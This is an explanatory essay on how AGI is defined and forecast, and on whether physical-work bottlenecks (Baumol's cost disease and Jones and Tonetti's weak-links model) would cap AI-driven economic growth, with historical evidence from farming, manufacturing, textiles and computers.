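The AI Impacts results show why differences between such forecasts should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. Both questions include physical work, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap must therefore come largely from the wording rather than from physical work, perhaps because thinking about whole occupations reminds people of the parts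 of a job that are hard to hand over.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, and its median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, expects it in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition behind these forecasts excludes physical occupations, yet the dates are 15 to 20 years later than the Metaculus medians for a system that has to handle a robot. A likely reason is that beating a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation is much harder than passing the exams and long conversation in the Metaculus definitions. The groups of forecasters also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the definition.

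Forecasts for a single definition can also shift over time by more than any of the gaps between the Metaculus questions. In 2020, Metaculus forecasters put the stronger milestone about fifty years away. By December 2024, they expected that milestone, including its robotics criterion, in 2031.

### Should a definition include physical ability?

One argument for leaving physical work out of the definition of AGI is that few people thought Stephen Hawking less intelligent because he could not move. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) proposes a "Helen-Hawking" model of AGI, named after Hawking and Helen Keller, the writer who was deaf and blind. An AGI of this kind would have human-level cognition without human-level senses or dexterity. It would still need some way to observe and affect the world, but a screen, keyboard and mouse might be enough.

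There is also a practical reason to leave physical abilities out of the definition. Morris and colleagues observed that these abilities seemed to be lagging behind others, so a definition that required them would exclude systems that people already have good reason to worry about. For example, an AI that could shut down a power grid by hacking it would be dangerous even if it couldn't do physical tasks.

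Many people use "AGI" as shorthand for a machine that can replace human workers in general, and much human work is physical. If a definition of AGI excludes that work, readers may expect economic effects that the system cannot produce. Hendrycks and colleagues address this by using a second term, Replacement AI, for the economic idea. This solves the problem in principle, but Replacement AI is an obscure term, while AGI appears in headlines.

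A better objection to excluding motor skills is that they are partly mental. Much of the skill in catching a ball or threading a needle lies in judging distances, predicting motion and correcting errors as they happen. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they don't want to measure the quality of actuators. That justifies ignoring a weak or clumsy robot hand, but not ignoring whether a system could control a good one. Testers could separate control from hardware by giving every system the same robot arm, and Metaculus's phrase about "appropriate actuators" comes close to this.

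The most ambitious argument is that general intelligence requires a body. Its defenders accept that machines without bodies can play chess or write programs, but they claim that general understanding comes from acting in the world and noticing what happens, as a child learns about weight by dropping things. Text records only what people thought worth writing down, and people rarely write down how hard to grip a wet glass. On this view, Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking aren't counterexamples, because Hawking could walk for the first two decades of his life and Keller learned words through her teacher's touch.

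Morris and colleagues concede that a body may turn out to be necessary for the knowledge behind some cognitive tasks. But they treat this as a possible requirement for building AGI, not as part of its definition. If it were true, developers would find that systems without bodies kept failing cognitive tests, so the definition would not need a physical test.

The evidence is mixed, but it goes against the strongest version of the claim that intelligence requires a body. Systems without bodies have improved quickly on remote work, and a general language model can control a robot arm it wasn't designed to control. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2025, it earned only 4 of 10 points for visual processing and none for visual reasoning, which fits the idea that a system needs to move around in a space to understand it. But its lowest score was zero for storing new long-term memories,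 which the lack of a body doesn't obviously explain.

Defenders of the argument can reply that language models get their physical knowledge from the people who wrote their training text, and that this knowledge will fail in unfamiliar situations. Marcus's test of cooking in an arbitrary kitchen would be a good way to check this.

Even if they are right, it follows only that an AI needs physical experience during its development. A few thousand robots or a good enough simulation might supply that experience, and developers could then copy the trained system onto any number of computers. Firms already use some of the humanoids they buy to produce training data. Training an AI this way would take far fewer robots than replacing the world's builders, cooks and nurses.

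## The bottleneck argument, premise by premise

If robots lag behind cognitive AI, an economy could in principle keep growing by making more of what machines do well and less of everything else. The bottleneck argument holds that this substitution mostly fails, and that growth eventually slows to the pace of the essential work that improves most slowly. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) used this argument to explain why American cities kept running short of money even under mayors who cut waste.

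### Baumol's two sectors

In one of Baumol's sectors, output per worker never changes. His extreme example is a half-hour horn quintet, which takes five players two and a half hours of labor between them, and which nobody wants to hear played by three. In the other sector, which includes most manufacturing, output per worker grows at a steady rate r. After t years the two sectors produce:

Y₁ = aL₁ and Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt)

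L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of workers, and a and b are constants. Wages in the two sectors rise together, because otherwise the horn players would eventually leave for the factory. The price of a concert relative to a factory good therefore rises without limit.

Now suppose people insist on the same mix of concerts and goods as before. Factory workers keep getting more productive, so holding Y₁/Y₂ constant requires L₁/L₂ to grow at rate r. If L₁/L₂ starts at K, it reaches Ke^(rt) after t years, and almost everyone ends up in the stagnant sector. Because the mix is fixed, the whole economy grows only as fast as L₁. With a fixed workforce, that rate is r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), which falls toward zero.

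With r at 10 percent and half the workforce starting in each sector, the formulas give:

| Year | Workers in the stagnant sector | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% a year |
| 10 | 73% | 2.7% a year |
| 20 | 88% | 1.2% a year |
| 30 | 95% | 0.5% a year |

Total output never quite doubles, because the stagnant sector can at most double its workforce and the fast sector's output must stay in fixed proportion to the stagnant sector's. Permanent productivity growth of 10 percent a year in half the economy therefore raises the level of total output but not its long-run growth rate. If productivity in the stagnant sector grew by 0.5 percent a year instead of not at all, total output growth would fall toward 0.5 percent a year.

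### From sectors to tasks

Half a century later, Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the same reasoning to a task model with σ below 1. As machines become plentiful, the tasks they do become cheap. Buyers respond only weakly to the lower prices, so the share of income spent on automated tasks falls. Automating more tasks raises that share, so the net effect depends on how fast automation spreads.

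In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People eventually do almost none, yet they still earn about two thirds of all income because their few tasks are scarce relative to the rest. Growth is steady in the later years and never explodes. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

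Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In the simplest version of their model, if every task but one has infinite output, total output equals the output of that last task. If the others are abundant but finite, total output is lower. A task limits output in this way only if it is scarce as well as necessary. A restaurant can't open without water, for example, but water rarely limits how many dinners it serves.

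Applied to AI and robots, the argument has four premises:

1. The economy cannot do without physical tasks.
2. Cognitive tasks substitute for them poorly, so σ is below 1.
3. People get better at physical tasks only slowly.
4. Machines cannot take those tasks over soon.

If all four premises hold, cognitive automation raises output toward a cap, after which growth falls back to the pace of the physical tasks. This conclusion follows algebraically, but the premises are empirical, and some are much easier to check than others. Economists can at least try to measure past values of σ and past improvements in how people work. But whether physical tasks stay necessary depends partly on what people choose to buy at prices nobody has yet seen, and the fourth premise is a forecast about engineering.

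### How high the cap is

Jones and Tonetti derive the cap by asking what would happen if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. The derivation needs only the CES function from the restaurant example. With A set to 1, it is:

Y^ρ = αR^ρ + (1−α)N^ρ

Let R be the tasks that machines perfect and N all the others. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so R^ρ shrinks to zero as R goes to infinity. Output then reaches a finite level, Y*, given by:

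Y*^ρ = (1−α)N^ρ

Neither α nor N is easy to observe, but income shares are. In competitive markets, each group of tasks earns a share of income equal to its term's share of the sum. If the perfected tasks earned a share s before the change, the others earned:

1 − s = (1−α)N^ρ / Y^ρ = (Y*/Y)^ρ

Solving for the gain, and using the fact that 1/ρ equals −σ/(1−σ), gives:

Y*/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so infinitely productive software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. At this value of σ, the arithmetic is the same as for a job that takes 100 hours, 2 of them spent on software. Doing the software work instantly leaves 98 hours, so people can complete about 2 percent more jobs in the same time.

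The result is very sensitive to σ, and to the share of income that the perfected tasks earn:

| σ | Output multiplied by, if s = 2% | Output multiplied by, if s = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 8,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 512 billion |

At σ = 0.99, perfect software alone would make output more than seven times as large. So a σ just below 1 guarantees a cap on output, but the cap could be too high to matter. The bottleneck argument rules out explosive growth only if σ is well below 1 or the perfected tasks earn a modest share of income. Both are true in Jones and Tonetti's example for cognitive work, where the tasks earn a third of GDP, σ is 0.3, and output rises by 18 percent.

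Many versions of the argument are weakest on the height of the cap. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite bottlenecks often fail to say how much growth the bottlenecks would allow. A twentyfold rise, as in the table's second row, would mean 35 percent growth a year if it took a decade, which would count as explosive even though it had to end. Jones and Tonetti do give a number, and anyone who doubts their inputs can use their formula to calculate another.

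The formula sets the cap too low because it leaves N unchanged, ignoring what people freed from the perfected tasks could produce elsewhere. Suppose software's 2 percent of GDP were all wages, and its former workers were as productive in other jobs as the people already doing them. The output of the other tasks would then also rise by about 2 percent, making the total gain about 4 percent instead of 2. This difference is small for software, but it would be much larger if half the labor force were freed, although a former accountant may not be a good electrician. Real gains would still fall short of the cap, because no machine is infinitely productive.

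Coey (2025) objects to the focus on total growth. Cost disease (Baumol's effect) can hold down the growth rate of the whole economy while AI transforms large parts of it and living standards rise a lot. This is right, as the history of electricity and the computer shows, but it does not refute the claim about explosive growth.

### Could people just buy other things?

Baumol's result depends on people wanting concerts and goods in the same proportions as before. Baumol also worked out what happens if they don't. If people always spend half their income on each sector, no workers move, the number of concerts stays the same, and factory output keeps growing. In the numerical example above, output weighted by spending would grow at 5 percent a year indefinitely instead of falling to 0.5 percent after thirty years.

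He cited many examples of people giving up stagnant products as their prices rose. Large stately houses had almost disappeared because even the wealthy balked at the cost of running them. Handmade furniture and made-to-measure clothes had become luxuries. Similarly, if AI made on-screen entertainment, advice and education nearly free, people might spend more of their lives on those and less on restaurant meals and home renovation.

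But people kept buying other stagnant services. Baumol noted that families paid rising college fees because many attractive jobs had come to require a degree. Demand for such services also grows as people get richer, which can outweigh the effect of higher prices. People who became twice as rich would almost certainly still pay to have a broken hip set, however cheap films became.

Shifting spending toward cheap cognitive products also helps only up to a point, because those products need physical work too. People who stopped going to restaurants and watched AI-made films instead would still depend on the workers who laid the cables and wired the data centers that deliver the films.

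The premise that physical tasks are necessary is uncontroversial if taken literally, because nobody expects an economy with no physical work. The bottleneck argument depends on how much physical work each unit of output needs, and whether that amount can keep shrinking. The parameter σ is meant to capture this, and constant spending shares are the case where σ equals 1.

### Is σ below 1?

Most of the direct evidence concerns how easily firms replace labor with capital. The studies that Jones and Tonetti cite put this elasticity between about 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those figures as an upper limit on σ and settle on 0.3. Their reason is that the figures partly reflect firms automating new tasks, while σ measures only how easily tasks substitute for one another when the set of automated tasks stays fixed.

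This evidence is limited because it is about capital and labor, while the argument is about cognitive and physical tasks, and AI firms and builders each use both capital and labor. Barnett's estimate for Epoch AI is well above 1, but it compares skilled with unskilled workers, which isn't the right comparison either. Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical tasks, which the dispute depends on.

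There may also be no single value of σ to find. A video call is a good substitute for a business trip, which is mostly physical transport, but no amount of analysis can replace turning a patient in bed. If AI makes the easy substitutions first, σ will fall over time, which would strengthen the bottleneck argument. But firms can redesign their products and methods more over thirty years than over three, which would make σ higher in the long run than in most data.

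Aghion and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think σ is below 1 in research. If it were above 1, researchers would not be a necessary input, and accumulating capital would be enough to make growth explode, even without automation. Economies have accumulated capital for two centuries, and growth hasn't exploded. This is a decent argument against a high σ across all research tasks, but it doesn't establish that σ is as low as 0.3, or that it is below 1 between one particular group of tasks and another.

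At σ = 1, output needs some physical work but has no cap. Aghion and colleagues show that income can then become infinite in finite time while people still do half the tasks in both production and research, provided new ideas raise output strongly enough and stay reasonably easy to find. With σ below 1, income in the same kind of model can become infinite in finite time only if machines do every task.

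### Do people really improve so slowly?

Jones and Tonetti use the example of inverting a matrix, which a college graduate without a computer probably does little better today than a graduate did in 1950. Their accounting for the American private business sector since 1950 is consistent with this. They find that changes in how well people do each task, together with all other productivity changes that don't come from machines, contributed at most −0.1 percent a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

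These figures depend on how quickly tasks moved from people to machines, which Jones and Tonetti took from ChatGPT's decade-by-decade estimates of the automated share of a long list of tasks. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the upper limit on people's improvement rises from −0.1 to 1.1 percent a year, and the machines' guaranteed advantage almost disappears. The premise still holds, because even 1.1 percent is far from explosive.

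Coey (2026) raises a better objection in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a better machine never makes a person better at the same task, but in practice people and machines often work on a task together. An electrician whose camera can locate a fault behind plaster will fix more houses in a day than one who has to open the wall.

Jones and Tonetti can answer that finding the fault and repairing it are separate tasks, and that the camera has automated only the first. That keeps the model consistent, but the premise becomes a claim about how much work is left for the electrician's hands if AI can take over the diagnosis, the paperwork, the ordering of parts and the driving. The less that is left, the more output the same number of electricians can support, even if each of them does the manual work no faster than in 1950.

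### Can a task stay manual forever?

The objection to the fourth premise comes from Baumol's own model. Wages in the stagnant sector keep rising, so the incentive to replace its workers keeps rising too. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch to a machine as soon as it does the task more cheaply than a person. Suppose a robot can rewire a room for $1,000 and an electrician charges $400. Firms would choose the electrician today, but if electricians' wages triple and the robot's costs don't change, they would switch to the robot even if it hasn't improved.

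Inventors respond to the same incentive. Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines across all tasks, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottleneck tasks, where a breakthrough would be most profitable.

One reply is that physical tasks may be unusually hard for machines. Jones and Tonetti appeal to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while skills that evolution refined over millions of years, such as walking and handling objects, tend to be hard for them. High wages don't lead to automation if no machine can do the job at any price. But the paradox describes which problems engineers have found difficult so far, and some physical tasks, such as threshing grain, were mechanized long before machines could write essays.

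Baumol went further and claimed that an activity's technology largely determines whether its productivity can keep growing. He classed retailing as stagnant. Yet in Jones and Tonetti's data, total factor productivity in American retail grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, the same rate as in car manufacturing. Even an economist as good as Baumol misclassified a large industry, which is a reason for some suspicion of present-day lists of work that machines will never do.

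The long-run outcome depends on the hardest task, and Jones and Tonetti distinguish three cases. In the first, machines can never do some tasks, say 5 percent of them. Output still rises a great deal as machines perfect the other 95 percent. Then growth slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, and labor's share of income climbs toward 100 percent. The cap is certain to be permanent only in this case.

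In the second case, machines are at least slightly capable of every task. Rising wages then make it worthwhile to automate every task within a finite time, even those machines do badly. From that point machines produce everything, including more machines, and growth explodes.

In the third, intermediate case, people always do some tasks, but the share of tasks they do shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Jones and Tonetti built examples of this case in which growth explodes and others in which it stays finite. The outcome depends on how strongly higher output, more research and further automation reinforce one another.

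The disagreement over dates is sharper than the one over the model. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to a talk by Jones, argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor, and predicts robots as capable as a typical person around 2030. The first claim follows from Jones and Tonetti's model, but the date has much less support. It rests partly on the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete on a computer, and the post simply claims that this trend extends to physical work.

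Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses Jones's reasoning to predict only that growth will stay modest for the next decade or two. This prediction needs a much weaker fourth premise than a permanent cap does, because enough physical tasks need to stay unautomated only until about 2045. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth looks the same in all three long-run cases for about 75 years, so economists won't soon be able to tell from growth figures which case applies.

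## What happened to the economic share of sectors automated in the past

Economists can check part of the argument about bottlenecks against the past, though settling it with growth figures may take decades. If σ is below 1, a sector's share of income should shrink as it is automated, even as its output grows. The smaller that share, the less further productivity gains in the sector add to GDP. A 10 percent rise in the productivity of a sector that makes up half the economy adds about 5 percent to GDP, but the same rise in a sector that makes up 1 percent adds only about 0.1 percent.

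### Farms, factories and services

Farming is the usual example of a shrinking sector. The US Department of Agriculture's historical figures give its share of the American economy:

| Year | Share of workers | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | – |
| 1930 | 22% | 7.7% |
| 1945 | 16% | 6.8% |
| 1970 | 4% | 2.3% |
| 2000–02 | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Farms became much more productive during the later part of this decline. In the data that Jones and Tonetti use, total factor productivity in agriculture grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2021, so a given amount of labor and capital produced about ten times as much in 2021 as in 1950.

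American manufacturing peaked later. In official statistics, it produced about 28 percent of GDP in 1953 and employed about 32 percent of workers outside farming. By 2023 those shares had fallen to about 10 and 8 percent. Over the same period, services, including government, grew from about 60 percent of GDP to more than 80 percent, and from just under 60 percent of nonfarm jobs to about 86 percent.

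England and Wales had industrialized earlier, but their employment later moved the same way. In census figures from the Office for National Statistics, agriculture and fishing employed 22 percent of workers in 1841, manufacturing 36 percent and services 33 percent. By 2011, services employed 81 percent, manufacturing 9 percent and agriculture less than 1 percent.

These series fit the claim that automated sectors shrink, but they don't measure physical work, because services include nurses, cleaners and cooks as well as accountants and programmers. Part of manufacturing's decline also comes from trade, since many goods Americans buy are now made abroad.

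### Falling prices and rising incomes

Farming's share fell partly because food became cheaper relative to other things and partly because people became richer. Only the change in relative prices is the Baumol effect.

With the CES function, the ratio of spending on food to spending on everything else is proportional to food's relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. Suppose food starts at half of all spending and its relative price falls by three quarters. Its share drops to 33 percent if σ is 0.5, stays at 50 percent if σ is 1, and rises to 80 percent if σ is 2.

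Rising incomes reduce food's share of spending even when prices don't change. A family whose income quadruples may buy better food, but it doesn't eat four times as much. If its food spending only doubles, food falls from half of its budget to a quarter. Economists call this Engel's law, after the nineteenth-century statistician Ernst Engel. It would have shrunk farming's share of the economy even if productivity had grown equally fast in every sector, whereas the Baumol effect depends on productivity growing faster in some sectors than in others.

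Epoch AI uses σ alone to explain farming's decline, but some of the decline would have happened at any σ. The decline is therefore weaker evidence about σ than it appears. As more direct evidence, Barnett's analysis mentions that economists often set the elasticity of substitution between food and other goods at around 0.5, which would make the price effect real but moderate.

Forecasts about AI that use the CES function have the same problem, because the function leaves out income effects. It predicts that people whose incomes double at constant prices will divide their spending exactly as before. If richer people prefer to spend the extra money on home renovation and personal care, physical work's share of spending could rise even with σ at 1.

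### Nordhaus's test of Baumol's predictions

Baumol's argument applies to many industries, so a few famous examples can't settle it. Nordhaus (2008) tested it in *Baumol's Diseases* using American industry data from 1948 to 2001. He asked whether prices rose faster than average in industries with slow productivity growth, whether those industries took a growing share of output, and whether their growth slowed the economy as a whole.

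Nordhaus found that stagnant industries, those with slow productivity growth, clearly had rising relative prices. Their real output (adjusted for price changes) fell relative to that of other industries. Industries with fast productivity growth tended to add jobs and hours more slowly, except within manufacturing. Stagnant industries also took a larger share of the economy over the period, which lowered overall productivity growth.

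The fall in the stagnant industries' relative real output is evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck argument, in which people buy the same mix of goods and services whatever the prices. Buyers did shift away from things that became expensive, but not enough to stop the stagnant industries' share of spending from rising. For example, if the relative price of a haircut rises by 50 percent and people buy 20 percent fewer haircuts relative to other things, relative spending on haircuts still rises by 20 percent.

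Overall productivity growth is an average across industries, weighted by their shares of spending. If an economy moves 10 percent of its spending from industries where productivity grows by 3 percent a year to industries where it grows by 0.5 percent, overall productivity growth falls by 0.25 percentage points. That is a serious loss for a country growing at 2 percent, but it accumulates over decades and leaves growth well above zero.

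Nordhaus's findings are limited evidence about automation for two reasons. Productivity can rise because of better products or management as well as new machines, so an industry with fast productivity growth isn't necessarily heavily automated. Statisticians also struggle to measure the quality of services. If a hospital charges more for an operation that now works better, statisticians may record some of the improvement as a price rise and so understate the hospital's productivity growth.

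### Why textiles grew

British textiles grew as a share of the economy during the Industrial Revolution, even as machines took over spinning and weaving. The economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that cotton made up 7 or 8 percent of British national income by about 1812, up from almost nothing fifty years earlier.

One reason is that demand for cotton responded strongly to its price. Most people owned few clothes, so they had plenty of uses for cheap cloth, and cotton could easily replace wool and linen. In the CES function, σ between cotton and other goods was probably above 1 at first.

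Exports also mattered a great deal. By the 1830s, cotton goods made up about half of British exports. A British mill that cut its prices could sell more cloth to its existing customers and also take customers from weavers abroad. Suppose the price of cloth halves and customers at home buy 40 percent more, so they spend 30 percent less. Foreign customers buy five times as much British cloth, mostly in place of cloth from elsewhere, so they spend two and a half times as much on it. If foreigners initially accounted for a third of sales, the industry's total revenue rises by 30 percent.

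Britain's textile boom is a poor model for the world economy because it depended partly on exports, and the world as a whole cannot export. Some of Britain's gain came at the expense of cloth makers in other countries, whose share of world cloth sales fell. A country that led in AI could likewise expand its cognitive sector by selling automated legal advice or software abroad, even as cognitive work's share of world output shrank. Explosive growth is a claim about world output, so the only relevant part of the textile boom is the part that came from people wanting more cloth.

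The boom also ended, and textiles are now a very small part of the British economy, partly because production moved to countries with lower wages and partly because people with full wardrobes don't spend much more when shirts get cheaper. The economic share of automated cognitive work could likewise grow while people find new uses for cheap software and advice, then shrink once they have most of what they want. In that case, economists could infer little about the long run from an early rise.

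### Machines and people since 1950

Jones and Tonetti based their low estimate of how fast people improve on an accounting of growth in the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023. They set σ at 0.3 and estimated how much of that growth came from machines improving, people improving, and automation.

Jones and Tonetti began with official data, in which total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year. When they split this growth between labor and capital, they found that labor became 2.3 percent more effective each year while capital became 1.0 percent less effective, despite seventy years of better machines. Their explanation is that automation spreads the available machines over more tasks, leaving less capital for each one, while people concentrate on fewer tasks and get more of each done.

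To separate this concentration from real improvement in people's work, they needed to know how fast automation had spread. They estimated that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The human share therefore fell from 67 to 19 percent, with machines taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

Let g be the growth of total factor productivity, a the growth in labor's effectiveness, x the automation rate and s capital's share of income. Jones and Tonetti show that machines' yearly lead over people at the level of tasks must satisfy:

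lead ≥ (g − [a − x/(1−σ)]) / s

With σ at 0.3, concentrating people on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points a year, of the growth in labor's effectiveness. That is slightly more than the total of 2.3 points, so the term in square brackets is about −0.1, leaving nothing for improvement in how people do each task. Dividing the remaining 1.3 points by capital's average share of 0.35 gives a lead of about 3.7 points, or 3.6 with unrounded inputs. In the five industries studied separately, the lead ranged from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

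They then imagined that automation froze in 1950, with machines improving as fast as they really did but never taking over another task. With σ at 0.3, the frozen set of tasks becomes so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent, and further improvement in the machines is worth very little. The freeze removes at least 87 percent of productivity growth, so productivity rises by about 12 percent over the whole period instead of about 140 percent.

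Their data also show that the average automated task lost income share, while machines as a whole kept theirs only because they kept taking on new tasks. In 1950, machines did 33 percent of tasks and earned 35 percent of income, so an average automated task earned about as much as an average human one. By 2023, machines did 81 percent of tasks but earned only 42 percent of income. People earned the other 58 percent from the remaining 19 percent of tasks, so an average human task earned almost six times as much as an automated one.

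### Weak points in the accounting

The ChatGPT estimates behind the automation rate come from Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. Jones and Tonetti limited the list to tasks that each industry had needed since 1950 and that people could in principle do, and weighted every task equally. In an earlier version of the paper, they called this step the key "weak link" in their results.

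The published instructions for the car industry tell ChatGPT to consider how many *farms* had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the instructions for agriculture. This mistake may not have affected the answers, but Jones and Tonetti have not yet repeated the exercise enough to say how much the answers vary. An error in the estimated rate would matter because halving it almost eliminates machines' guaranteed lead over people.

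The result also depends on σ. The freeze removes at least 57 percent of productivity growth if σ is 0.1, 87 percent if it is 0.3 and 134 percent if it is 0.5. A figure above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The loss rises with σ because the method attributes more of labor's measured growth to automation when σ is higher. If σ is 0.5, the method implies that people's performance and all other sources of productivity together got worse by at least 0.9 percent a year. That is hard to believe and suggests that σ is lower or ChatGPT's automation rate is too high.

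The headline number has changed with the value of σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026) used σ = 0.5 in their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, and reported the 134 percent loss. Halving the automation rate in that version reduced the loss to 45 percent. By March they had changed σ to 0.3, and by July Bayesian Investor was describing a version with σ at 0.2. A summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes "around half" of past growth to automation, which is a safer figure to remember than 87 percent.

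The freeze is also an accounting exercise, not a prediction of what would have happened. As Jones and Tonetti acknowledge, inventors who couldn't automate new tasks would presumably have put more effort into helping people do the old ones. Because Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1, their accounting can't be evidence that it is. Better evidence comes from elsewhere, such as the falling share of income that goes to computers.

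### Physical work without general-purpose robots

Much of the automation in these figures involved physical work, and special-purpose machines did most of it. A combine harvester can replace dozens of people threshing grain by hand, but it can't weld a car. Farmers first tilled the soil by hand, later used an ox and plow, and now use tractors that steer by GPS. None of these methods needed a machine that could walk and use its hands like a person.

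The history therefore shows that physical work can be automated without humanoid robots. It also shows that automating physical work can cause the same bottleneck as automating cognitive work. When machines made farming and manufacturing more productive, spending and jobs moved toward services that were harder to automate, many of them cognitive. If AI automates cognitive work while σ is below 1, spending should move back toward the physical work that people still do.

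Special-purpose machines have worked best where the same task is repeated thousands of times in a setting that engineers can control. A factory brings each car to the welding robot in the same position, while an electrician renovating houses finds different wiring in each one. The remaining physical jobs may therefore be harder to automate than those already automated, and many are too varied to justify the cost of designing a machine for each.

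AI could lower that design cost without any progress in general-purpose robots. Suppose a specialized machine costs $50 million to design and only a thousand customers want one, so each has to pay $50,000 for the design alone. If AI did 90 percent of the engineering for almost nothing, each customer's share would fall to about $5,000, and some machines that were never worth designing would become profitable. People would still have to build, install and repair them, at least at first.

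At the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, machines would need about forty years to take over half of the tasks that people still do. Bayesian Investor objects that a general-purpose robot could take over many tasks at once, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of recent AI. This is a good reason not to treat the historical rate as an upper limit. But no economy has yet used such robots in large numbers, so the historical data offer little support for any particular date by which they would transform physical work.

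## The computer productivity paradox as evidence

Computers are the closest historical precedent for automating only cognitive work. Within a few decades they made calculating, filing and copying almost free, while builders, cooks and nurses worked much as before. If cheap cognitive work were enough to transform an economy, the growth figures from the computer age should contain some sign of it.

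### Solow's remark and the growth figures

In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers since the 1950s. Yet output per hour of work grew by nearly 3 percent a year in the quarter-century before 1973 and only about half as fast in the years since. Productivity growth recovered in 1995 and slowed again around 2004.

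Economists use growth accounting to divide productivity growth among its sources. They multiply each type of capital's share of income by its growth per hour worked. If computers earn 1 percent of income and the stock of computers per hour grows by 20 percent in a year, computers add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth. Economists then add the efficiency gains of the firms that make the technology. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel did the best-known work of this kind. Their 2013 update with David Byrne, *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, gives roughly these figures for American business outside farming:

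| Period | Productivity growth per year | Percentage points from information technology | Technology's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.6% | 0.8 | About half |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1% | 1.5 | About half |
| 2004–2012 | 1.6% | 0.6 | About 40% |

On these figures, computers did contribute to growth in Solow's day, but everything else had slowed down. Jones suggests that inventions such as electricity and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing rather than made it faster. If he is right, a flat growth rate doesn't show that a technology did little, because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without it.

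The boom also looks more like a one-time rise in the level of productivity than a lasting increase in its growth rate. Productivity grew 1.5 percentage points a year faster for nine years, which left it about 14 percent higher than the old pace would have, and then growth returned to that pace.

### Too few computers, or bad measurement?

One explanation for the paradox is that there weren't yet enough computers to matter. Oliner and Sichel argued this in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994). They found that computer hardware made up only about 2 percent of business capital, so even very fast growth in hardware could add little to output growth. This explanation fits the timing of the boom, which came once firms had accumulated far more hardware and software, but it can't explain why growth slowed again after 2004, when computers were everywhere.

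Growth accounting is also limited as evidence because it assumes that a dollar invested in computers earns about the same return as a dollar invested in anything else. If computers brought unusually large benefits, the method would attribute them to some other source.

Another explanation is that the benefits were real but statisticians missed them. The economist Zvi Griliches pointed out in 1994 that about three quarters of computer investment had gone to industries such as finance, trade and services, whose output is hard to measure. For example, a cash machine that saves customers a trip during banking hours makes them better off, but the bank's recorded output may hardly change.

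The Adam Smith Institute's *We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI* makes a similar argument about free services. A couple of hundred Facebook engineers ran free internet calling for what are now some 4 billion users, so the statistics count the engineers' hours but almost no output. The post calls this a recorded fall in productivity, but a few hundred engineers are far too few to lower a national average. The important omission is therefore the value that callers receive.

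Bad measurement can explain a slowdown in productivity growth only if it got worse when growth slowed, and statisticians already struggled to measure services in 1960. Chad Syverson tested this explanation for the slowdown after 2004. He calculated that by 2015 the slowdown was reducing US output by nearly $3 trillion a year, and that published estimates of the unrecorded benefits of digital technology were much too small to account for the loss.

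### Rebuilding the factory

The economic historian Paul David offered a more hopeful explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors drove only about 5 percent of the machinery in American factories. Many early adopters had replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine.

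The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But owners of serviceable old factories had little reason to tear them down, so the change took decades. Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped by about 5 percentage points in the 1920s, and David statistically linked about half of the jump to the spread of these smaller motors.

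Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this idea into a theory of measurement, the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns 10 of them to redesign its procedures around a new technology. Its measured output per worker falls by about 10 percent that year, because statisticians don't count a better procedure as output. Once the redesign is finished, output rises, and statisticians record the gain as productivity growth, although it is partly a return on the earlier, unrecorded investment. Measured productivity therefore dips before it climbs, like the letter J.

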